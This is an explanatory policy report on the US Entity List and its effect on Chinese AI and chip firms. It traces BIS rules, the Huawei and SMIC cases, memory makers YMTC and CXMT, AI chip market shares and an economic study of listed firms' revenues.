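# Is the US Entity List effective at slowing Chinese AI and chip firms?

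## What does an Entity List designation do, and whom has the US listed?

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals that may receive US-controlled goods, software and technology only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, publishes and enforces it. BIS issued the first version in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Since 2019 the US has used it against much of China's technology industry, including the telecoms and chip-design company Huawei, the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory-chip maker YMTC and many AI developers.

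*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts more than 1,300 Chinese firms added since 2013. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, counted more than 3,400 entities on the whole list in September 2025. These totals count each legal entity separately, so one business can account for many of them. Huawei accounted for 153 by August 2020.

It is hard to tell whether the list has slowed these firms, partly because the US imposed other controls on all of China over the same years. The answer depends a good deal on what a listing legally does.

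### From committee vote to licence refusal

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also have seats. Adding an entry takes a majority vote, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a firm on the list.

To list a firm, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. The committee cited a pending US indictment when it listed Huawei in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, saying Huawei might otherwise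 use them to get round the restrictions. BIS does not have to give notice or invite comments before an addition takes effect.

An Entity List designation places a legal duty on the listed firm's suppliers. Anyone who wants to send Huawei, for example, an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers) must first get a licence. This covers ordinary commercial parts as well as advanced ones, whether they are shipped from California, re-exported from Germany or transferred between two companies inside China. Most of the licence exceptions available for other exports do not apply. Listing does not fine the firm, freeze its assets or stop it from selling to Americans.

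Each entry also carries a licensing policy, so listed firms can face quite different treatment. Huawei's entry has a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Other entries call for case-by-case review, and SMIC's mixes the two. Despite the presumption of denial for Huawei, a temporary general licence at first let suppliers keep supporting its existing networks and handsets. BIS replaced that licence in August 2020 with a narrow allowance for security work.

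### A chip made in Taiwan

The licence requirement covers only items subject to US rules. American-made goods count wherever they are in the world. Foreign-made goods count if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 25 percent for goods going to China. They also count if they fall under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

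The US added Huawei and its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, to the Entity List in May 2019. For the next year, the contract manufacturer TSMC could still ship phone processors that HiSilicon designed in China and TSMC made in Taiwan, without a licence. The processors were foreign-made and contained little US content, because the American machines used to make them did not become part of the chips. The direct product rule did not cover them either, since at the time it applied only to foreign goods that the US controlled for national security reasons and to certain military and space items.

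BIS changed this on May 15, 2020, with a rule that attached a footnote to every Huawei entry (Federal Register, 2020). A foreign-made chip now came under US rules if a firm with that footnote had designed it, the plant depended on essential equipment (including testing equipment) that was a product of specified US technology or software, and the seller knew the chip was going to a firm with the footnote. Every leading chip plant used such equipment, so TSMC now needed a licence for HiSilicon's processor. Chips already in production on May 15 could still ship without a licence until September 14.

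The May rule still let Huawei buy standard processors designed by other companies. On August 17, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by extending the control to chips regardless of who designed them. Under its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the control applies whenever the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in its bulletin *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, interpreted this as covering a wide range of off-the-shelf products. From autumn 2020, Taiwanese plants therefore legally needed American permission to ship Huawei any chips, whether Huawei's own designs or standard products. The listing's effect on Huawei's chip supply is therefore best dated from September 2020 rather than May 2019.

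The rule applies to much more than chip plants. In June 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that two of its German subsidiaries had produced for Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rule covered these products because equipment and microcontrollers essential to making them were direct products of US technology.

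Most entries on the list have no such footnote. BIS wrote comparable rules in October 2022 for listed firms involved in supercomputing and AI, and in December 2024 for certain chipmakers. The remaining entities lose access to American goods but can still buy much of what is made outside the United States.

### Listing and country-wide controls

An Entity List designation restricts sales to a named buyer, while a country-wide control restricts sales of a product to every buyer in China, listed or not. In October 2022 BIS imposed country-wide controls on advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips need.

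People often credit the Entity List with effects of the country-wide controls. After October 2022, an unlisted Chinese cloud company needed a licence for Nvidia's best data-centre chips, just as a listed one did, and BIS was about as unlikely to grant it. A listing therefore adds little to the restrictions on those chips. It mainly affects access to items that the country-wide controls leave unrestricted, such as tools for older generations of chips, spare parts, ordinary components and most design software. Anyone claiming that a listing held a firm back after 2022 should therefore name something that the firm lost but its unlisted Chinese competitors could still buy.

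The US can also change one kind of control without changing the other. According to Miller & Chevalier, in January 2026 the administration replaced the presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review, provided that exporters meet conditions on security, testing and production. This eased a control on products but removed no one from the Entity List.

The Pentagon's separate 1260H list restricts procurement, not exports. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026) that the Defense Department added Alibaba to that list in June 2026.

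### The main listings, 2019 to 2025

| Date | Whom BIS listed | Ground it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates | Indictment over breaches of Iran sanctions |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, developers of face and speech recognition, among 28 additions | Part in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang |
| December 2020 | SMIC | Links to China's military industry |
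| December 2022 | YMTC, among 36 additions | Risk of passing goods to Huawei and other listed firms |
| October 2023 | Biren and Moore Threads, designers of AI chips | Development of advanced computing chips |
| December 2024 | 140 additions, many of them Chinese chip plants and makers of chipmaking equipment | Advancing China's chip production for military ends |
| January 2025 | Zhipu, a developer of large language models | AI research that aids military modernisation |
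| March 2025 | Six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur | Supercomputers for military use |

The right-hand column shows how the purpose of listings changed. The US first listed Huawei over an alleged crime, using deception to supply US goods and banking services to Iran. Fifteen months later, BIS justified its wider rule against Huawei as necessary to limit the company's use of US technology to design and produce goods abroad. By 2023 the US no longer needed a separate offence to list a company, and it listed Biren and Moore Threads for developing the kind of chip it did not want China to have. Albertson and colleagues describe the same shift across US export controls as a whole, from preventing proliferation and dealings with sanctioned states to broadly denying technology.

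The change was not clear-cut. The October 2019 listings concerned human rights, and within days of Huawei's listing, President Trump said that a trade deal with China might include the company.

### The list in the trade truce

Bargaining became the main factor in late 2025. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, counted additions for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names every 35 days on average. It added none after October 2025, and by June 26, 2026, the gap had lasted eight months, the longest since 2008.

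The slowdown had started somewhat earlier than that count suggests. Kharon noted at the time that the September 2025 round was the first since March. It added 32 entities, 23 of them Chinese companies, during trade talks. A further round took effect on October 8, with 29 entries, 19 of them under China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). At the end of October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade-war truce in Busan, South Korea. Koren and Spicher report that the Commerce Department then paused export-control actions affecting China. It also suspended for a year the Affiliates Rule, which extends listing to any firm at least half owned by listed firms.

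When that year ran out, both governments extended their concessions for about two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10, 2027. On November 9, 2026, the day that extension took effect, China's commerce ministry suspended its own measures against certain American firms for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the ministry linked the step to the latest round of trade talks. The matched timing is hard to read as a judgement about the security risk of any particular Chinese firm.

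BIS resumed additions on November 23, 2026, when it listed seven companies. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have reached China, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which disputes the decision. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that these were the first additions since October 2025. At its earlier average pace, BIS would have made about eleven rounds of additions during the 411-day pause. One round aimed at a single suspected diversion network is not yet a return to the earlier practice.

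The pace of updates matters because the list identifies its targets by name. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company took new names. Without updates, the list covers fewer of the real buyers each month, even if every existing entry stays in force.

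### What would count as effective?

Because these aims vary, the effectiveness of a listing can be judged in at least three ways: whether the firm shrank, whether its technology is behind where it would otherwise be, and how much the listing hurt the US. A listing can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

The easiest effect to measure is the change in a firm's size. Albertson and colleagues compare the revenue, staff and assets of listed and unlisted Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024, and find that listing makes firms smaller but does not, on average, put them out of business. A firm can shrink without becoming less capable, however. Several papers in their survey of earlier research found that listed firms responded by spending more intensively on research or filing more patents.

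Effects on technology are closer to what the US has said it wants since 2020, but they are much harder to judge. A listed chipmaker that has reached a new generation of manufacturing might have got there years sooner with free access to foreign tools, and its gap behind TSMC existed before the listing, so neither the progress nor the gap proves whether the listing worked. It is more useful to compare a listed firm with its own progress and plans before listing, and with similar Chinese firms that stayed off the list. These comparisons are less clear after October 2022, because the country-wide controls held back listed and unlisted firms together.

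Listing a firm costs American suppliers sales. They may lose more if unlisted Chinese customers start replacing American parts for fear of being listed next. The benefit to the US depends largely on whether the listed firm can find the same product elsewhere. If a Japanese or Chinese supplier can fill the order, the American company loses a customer with little effect on the listed firm.

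## Did listing slow Huawei and SMIC?

Huawei's sales kept growing for more than a year after the US listed it in May 2019, then fell by more than a quarter. Huawei reported revenue of 721 billion yuan for 2018. Revenue rose 19 percent to 859 billion in 2019 and reached a record 891 billion in 2020, according to Huawei's five-year accounts. It dropped to 637 billion in 2021, barely moved in 2022 and rose to 704 billion in 2023. eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* gives 862 billion for 2024, and Huawei (2026) reported 881 billion for 2025. Revenue in 2025 was almost back to its 2020 level, before adjusting for inflation.

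Phones account for most of the fall in Huawei's revenue. In 2021, revenue from its consumer business halved, while sales to telecoms carriers fell 7 percent and sales to other businesses grew 2 percent, according to TechNode (2022). *Backfire*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, shows the same pattern in market shares.

| Huawei's share of | Before | Low point | Later |
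| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Near zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphone sales in China | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
| World smartphone processors (HiSilicon) | 16% (second quarter of 2020) | Zero (second quarter of 2022) | 4% (first quarter of 2025) |
| World telecom equipment | 29% (early 2018) | – | 31% (2024) |

Some of the phone business that Huawei lost survived under a new owner. In 2020 the restrictions forced Huawei to sell its budget brand, Honor, to a group of private and state-backed investors. The new owner was not on the Entity List, so Honor could keep importing foreign chips. From 2022 to 2024 Huawei and Honor together averaged 29 percent of the Chinese phone market.

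Huawei's telecom equipment business was better protected. The company's stock of raw materials grew by 86 percent between 2017 and 2018, and ITIF reports that Huawei also placed large orders with TSMC for 7 nm chips. Base stations sell in far smaller numbers than phones, so a stockpile of chips lasts longer. Chinese state firms also kept buying from Huawei. China Mobile gave it about 60 percent of its 5G base-station contracts in 2021.

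### Why the 2020 rule hit harder than the 2019 listing

In the first nine months of 2019, Huawei's revenue rose 24.4 percent and its phone shipments rose 26 percent, to more than 185 million, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei revenue surges 24.4% to $86 bn in three quarters of 2019*. HiSilicon's market share peaked in the second quarter of 2020, a year after the listing.

This timing fits the legal gap that let TSMC keep making HiSilicon's chips. Huawei was then one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process. A study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), dates the end of that relationship to late 2020, when the extended foreign direct product rule took full effect. Fortune (2025) also places the sharp fall in revenue after the 2020 controls. Deccan Herald attributes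 the fall to the loss of both advanced chips and Google's Android system.

The original listing did some harm by itself. ITIF found that in the first year of restrictions, Huawei's revenue grew 12 percent in China but fell 14 percent elsewhere. Losing Google's apps would produce this split, because China already blocks Google's services, but so would the separate American campaign to keep Huawei out of other countries' 5G networks. The revenue figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

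The 2020 rule applies to Huawei through its Entity List entry, so Huawei's loss of TSMC as a supplier is still an effect of the list, though of an unusually strong form of listing.

### What BIS still allowed

Licences reduced the listing's effect on Huawei. Intel and Qualcomm announced in November 2020 that they could sell Huawei a limited range of products, and BIS did not revoke those licences until May 2024. Huawei put Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, but only versions limited to 4G.

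SMIC faced milder terms than Huawei from the start. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to license applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and it reviewed other applications case by case. (These figures label generations of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser, more capable chips.) Many of the machines that etch, coat and print 28 nm chips can also make 7 nm chips, so they were not "uniquely required" for advanced chips and the presumption of denial did not cover them.

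BIS used this discretion to approve most applications to supply Huawei and SMIC, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth about $42 billion for SMIC's. These approvals represented 69 percent of the applications to supply Huawei and more than 90 percent of those to supply SMIC. Republicans in Congress attacked the approvals as far too generous, while the Commerce Department cautioned that an approved licence does not necessarily mean the goods were shipped.

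The dollar totals overstate what suppliers sold. The $61 billion equals more than half of Huawei's 2021 revenue. ITIF cites anecdotal evidence that American suppliers accounted for only 5 to 10 percent of Huawei's operating costs from 2021 to 2024, down from about a third before the restrictions. The approval rates are better evidence of leniency, although companies may have applied mainly for sales they expected BIS to allow. SMIC's suppliers had an approval rate above 90 percent, so the listing blocked little of what they asked to sell.

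### How SMIC reached 7 nm

Chipmakers print circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto silicon. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in a single exposure. SMIC has only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. To print finer lines, it uses multi-patterning, which builds up one layer of a chip in several passes.

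Ahmad and Wagner worked out one such sequence from cross-sections of a Huawei phone processor. The plant prints ridges 128 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the ridges. This leaves two lines of film for every ridge, 64 nm apart. Repeating the process halves the spacing to 32 nm. The general approach was not new. TSMC first used EUV in a later version of its 7 nm process, so the original version did not use it.

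SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019 and was shipping 7 nm chips by mid-2022. The listing therefore failed to achieve the aim written into SMIC's entry, which was to keep the company from getting past the 10 nm limit in its licence terms. SMIC passed that limit less than two years after it was listed, and before the US imposed country-wide controls on chipmaking tools in October 2022.

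Progress has been slower since. SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. Its third, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 processor in late 2025, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled evolution of 7 nm technology. 3DTested reports that SMIC got this far with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. The slowdown is consistent with the October 2022 controls having an effect, but they may not explain all of it, because each step with DUV machines is harder than the last.

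N+3 packs in about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. To reach this density, SMIC uses extra masks and accepts a greater risk of misaligned layers. N+3's tightest wiring layer needs the four-fold patterning described above, while N6 needs only two-fold patterning. Tom's Hardware lists higher cost and yield risk among the consequences.

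Yield is the share of dies (single pieces of processed silicon) that work. SMIC does not publish its yield, and TechInsights said only that it expected "significant yield challenges". Defects lower the yield of AI chips more than that of phone chips because AI chips use larger dies. In an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The 70 percent is an assumption, but Huawei's move to smaller dies suggests that the problem is real. Its 2025 AI chip used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip uses two of about 400. On the same assumption, this change would roughly double the yield, from 18 to 35 percent.

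In October 2026, N+3 was still the most advanced SMIC process known to be used in a product. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the processor in Huawei's newest flagship phone bonds an N+3 die to an N+2 die, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, fits more transistors into the same area by stacking them rather than shrinking them. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but would cost more and leave less margin for error than any SMIC process so far.

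None of this has hurt SMIC's business. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, with 93.7 percent of its capacity in use. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 91 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese chip designers that cannot use foreign plants have few alternatives to SMIC.

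### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. The average Huawei chip would have about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. That share would rise to 6 percent if Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range and Nvidia's at the bottom.

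The figures compare specifications, and Huawei's chips probably perform worse in use because its software is less mature. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, roughly matches the memory speed of Nvidia's H100 but has half its arithmetic performance.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many good chips Huawei can make. Generating each new piece of text with a language model requires reading the model's stored parameters again, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects 240,000 to carry Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 would use stockpiled Samsung HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled in during 2026.

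Because of the HBM shortage, Huawei had to settle for slower memory in the other 750,000 chips, half of its output. It designed them for processing a user's prompt, a stage that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating the reply.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors. These figures account for about 230,000 of the chips, so excluding them would lower Huawei's share but not change the overall conclusion.

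The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters more. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 export control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory would account for less of the gap by then, because Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. Its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold, largely because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

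Other Chinese designers may run short of manufacturing capacity before they run short of memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm output a more immediate constraint than design skill. This is compatible with Epoch AI's view of Huawei, because a company with a large share of SMIC's output can still lack memory for its dies, while a smaller rival may struggle to get dies at all.

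### Which restriction caused which shortage

| What Huawei or SMIC lacks | Main cause | Does it also bind unlisted Chinese firms? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's plants for phone chips | Huawei's listing plus the 2020 foreign direct product rule | No |
| TSMC's plants for advanced AI chips | The same, joined by country-wide controls from October 2022 | Yes, since 2022 |
| American chip-design software for less advanced chips | Huawei's listing | No |
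| EUV machines | Dutch export policy | Yes |
| Other tools for advanced chips | Country-wide controls from October 2022, with allied controls | Yes |
| HBM | Country-wide control from December 2024 | Yes |

In the two rows marked "No", Huawei's listing clearly has an effect that other controls do not. Honor, for comparison, kept its access to foreign chips after Huawei sold it. For AI chips, the listing cut Huawei off from TSMC two years before other Chinese designers lost access, though Huawei later obtained TSMC dies through another Chinese company, Sophgo.

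The table has no separate row for SMIC's listing because the Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China before BIS listed SMIC, and the later limits on SMIC's tools also apply to its unlisted competitors. The listing may have delayed particular machines or spare parts, but SMIC did not obviously slow down from 2020 to 2022.

A listing can fail even when its terms are strict, as happened with HBM. Under the August 2020 rule, a foreign memory maker using American technology needed a licence to supply Huawei, but unlisted Chinese firms could still buy HBM freely until the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile went to Huawei. The supply tightened only when the US controlled HBM for every buyer in China. Ordinary memory has no country-wide control, and Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in Huawei's Kirin 9030 package that was made on a process that reached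 volume production only in 2022, after the rule took effect.

### More innovative, or years behind?

ITIF argues that the controls backfired and made Huawei more innovative. Huawei says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. HarmonyOS, the operating system it built as a fallback for Android, runs on more than a billion devices. The company added more than 17,000 research staff between 2019 and 2024, and in 2025 it spent 192 billion yuan, or 21.8 percent of its revenue, on research and development.

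These figures show a more self-reliant company, but they are weaker evidence that the controls increased innovation. Research spending as a share of revenue rises when revenue falls, even if the spending doesn't change. Huawei's 2023 research budget was 23.4 percent of that year's sales, but would have been 18.5 percent of its 2020 sales. In ITIF's own data, Huawei's research spending more than tripled between 2013 and 2020 and grew more slowly afterwards. Work that led to HarmonyOS began in about 2013 or 2014, after a 2012 congressional report warned about Huawei. The threat of restrictions may have encouraged that work, but the listing came too late to have started it.

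Huawei can also replace a part it used to buy without moving ahead of competitors. The state helped pay for the replacements. ITIF counts about $30 billion in support for Huawei to acquire two chip plants and build at least three more.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even with those assumptions, Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI later assumed fewer chips for 2026 and estimated almost the same percentage. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

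Both forecasts rely on company roadmaps and uncertain production figures. They also predict the gap with Nvidia, which depends on Nvidia's progress as well as on American controls. McGuire credits the equipment controls more than Huawei's listing, so the analysis is better evidence for country-wide controls than for the Entity List.

Huawei's own history is a fairer test of the listing. In 2020 Huawei, like Apple, was designing phone chips for TSMC's 5 nm process. Six years later, its best phone chip is made on an SMIC process about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm, and TSMC has moved on to 3 nm. Ahmad and Wagner report that the main processor core in Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57 percent faster on integer calculations than the one in Huawei's Kirin 9030 at similar power. Without the listing and the 2020 rule, Huawei would very probably still be having its phone chips made on TSMC's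 newest processes.

ITIF's argument is stronger on software and over a longer period. Epoch AI accepts that the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese AI developers a reason to adapt their models to Huawei's Ascend chips and help Huawei fix its programming tools, which could make each later chip more useful. The effect is still small. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

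## How have other listed firms fared, and what has listing cost American suppliers?

Huawei could redesign its products and rely on the Chinese state for support, but most listed firms are far smaller. Albertson and other economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, estimate that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, staff by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. These are averages over the five years after listing.

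The study followed 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. It measured how each firm's accounts changed after listing, then subtracted the change over the same years at comparable firms that BIS had not listed. Country-wide controls apply to both groups, so the subtraction should remove much of their effect. It works less well for advanced chip firms, because BIS was more likely to list them and the country-wide controls also affected them most.

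Listed firms' revenue was 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. The firms ran down their cash but mostly kept their buildings and machines. The study found no significant change in profit or in solvency, the ability to cover debts.

A listing restricts what a firm can buy, so it is not obvious why its sales should fall so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products got worse without American parts, that customers avoided a blacklisted supplier, or that firms could not make enough to fill their orders, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

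The sample covers only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms with Chinese addresses, because the rest had not published enough accounts. Each firm needed at least three years of data after listing, which excludes firms that closed or stopped reporting. It also excludes every firm BIS listed from 2023 onwards, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. The firms in the sample had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing. Huawei's revenue in 2020 was more than 1,200 times that, so the 58 percent figure is a poor guide to how listing affects a national champion.

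Some of the shrinkage may also come from listed firms moving contracts to new, unlisted affiliates, which lowers the listed firms' own revenue even though the business continues. The study could not track such moves.

### Do listed firms innovate more?

Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that found higher research intensity, more patent filings or better innovation performance at listed firms. He and Lyu (2025) found that innovation also rose at other companies in a listed firm's business group. Liu and colleagues (2024) studied an older rule, from 2007, that restricted certain exports for Chinese military use, and found that firms exposed to it raised their research spending by roughly 50 percent.

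Research intensity, research spending as a share of revenue, is as weak a guide here as it was for Huawei. If a firm's revenue fell by 58 percent and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would be 2.4 times as high. Patent counts avoid this problem, but a patent on a substitute for an American part may only show that a firm is catching up. The 2007 result measures spending directly, but it concerns a product control, not the Entity List.

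The MITRE figures are consistent with a modest effect of this kind. Listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, software and licensing rights, fell by 61 percent on average but partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. These firms may well have become both smaller and more inventive.

### Two memory makers, one listed

YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data even when a device is off. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory a processor uses while it runs. BIS listed YMTC in December 2022. It had not listed CXMT by November 12, 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026).

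YMTC's technology has kept improving. Flash makers fit more data on a chip by stacking more layers of memory cells. Shortly before the listing, TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a product on sale, one of the first anywhere with more than 200 layers. In early 2025 it found one with 294 layers. By then the South Korean company SK Hynix had started making 321-layer chips, so YMTC had fallen slightly behind the leaders. YMTC has also kept expanding. In September 2025 it set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan in capital for a third phase of its Wuhan operations.

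CXMT has grown much faster. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), 613 percent more than a year earlier and over five times SMIC's, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and higher prices during a DRAM shortage that began in 2025. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company wants to use the shortage to expand abroad.

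CXMT's absence from the list is disputed in Washington. Shepardson cites an earlier Reuters report that the Trump administration had held off listing CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks. On November 12 Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology. In July the chair of the House committee on China had called for banning American companies from buying memory from CXMT or YMTC, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026), in *美國會議員籲川普政府，禁止美企採購中國記憶體晶片*.

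Adding CXMT to the Entity List would meet only part of these demands, because American companies could still buy its memory. The House chair was asking for a ban on purchases from YMTC more than three years after BIS had listed it.

The stronger argument for listing CXMT is that it is one of the Chinese companies trying to produce HBM, the memory made from stacked DRAM whose short supply limits Huawei's output of AI chips. Listing could cut CXMT off from spare parts and older tools that country-wide controls still allow. It could also slow the growth of ordinary memory supply during a shortage.

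CXMT denies that it is a military company. The Pentagon put it on the separate 1260H list in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). In its lawsuit, CXMT argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification, Tom's Hardware reports. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it makes defence hardware, but its memory might still help Huawei.

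The gap between the two companies is weak evidence of what listing does. They sell different products, and CXMT's revenue rose partly because DRAM prices did. The October 2022 country-wide controls also restrict American tools for making flash with 128 or more layers and for advanced DRAM, so both companies lost access to important equipment. A fairer test would be whether CXMT received tools and parts that YMTC did not, counting only those the country-wide controls left unrestricted.

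### AI companies on and off the list

Listed companies lead the Chinese market for home-grown AI chips. The table combines figures from the market researcher IDC, as Zhang reports them, with each company's listing status at the time.

| Supplier | Share of China's data-centre AI chips, first half of 2026 | On the Entity List? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 34% | American company |
| Huawei | 28% | Since May 2019 |
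| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | No |
| Cambricon | 5% | Since December 2022 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | No |
| Hygon | 3% | Since June 2019 |

The three listed designers had 36 percent of the market, and the two unlisted ones had 11 percent. BIS tends to list the strongest companies, so this gap does not show that listing helped them. Moore Threads and MetaX are a closer match, since both design graphics processors for AI. BIS listed Moore Threads in October 2023 but does not appear to have listed MetaX. In the third quarter of 2026, Moore Threads had revenue of 1.55 billion yuan and MetaX had 1.5 billion. Moore Threads' revenue had grown by 1,774 percent, from only about 83 million yuan a year earlier.

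Moore Threads' sales show no sign that listing has handicapped it, and country-wide controls are a likely reason. A listed AI chip designer mainly loses access to foreign plants such as TSMC's, but MetaX cannot freely use those plants for its most advanced chips either. Both companies also sell to customers who can no longer buy all the Nvidia chips they want.

For companies that develop AI models, the list made more difference before 2025. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H20, that it could sell without a licence to Chinese companies that were not on the list, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. SenseTime and iFlytek, which BIS had listed in 2019, could not legally buy them without a licence. Zhipu came under the same restriction when BIS listed it in January 2025.

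This advantage did not last. The US restricted the H20 in 2025 and later reversed the decision. ITIF cites reports that China then barred its technology companies from buying the chip, starting in September 2025. The case-by-case licensing that the US introduced in January 2026 could help unlisted developers again, but only if both governments allow the sales.

Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule as applying to "Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities". It therefore covers Chinese developers that are not on the Entity List.

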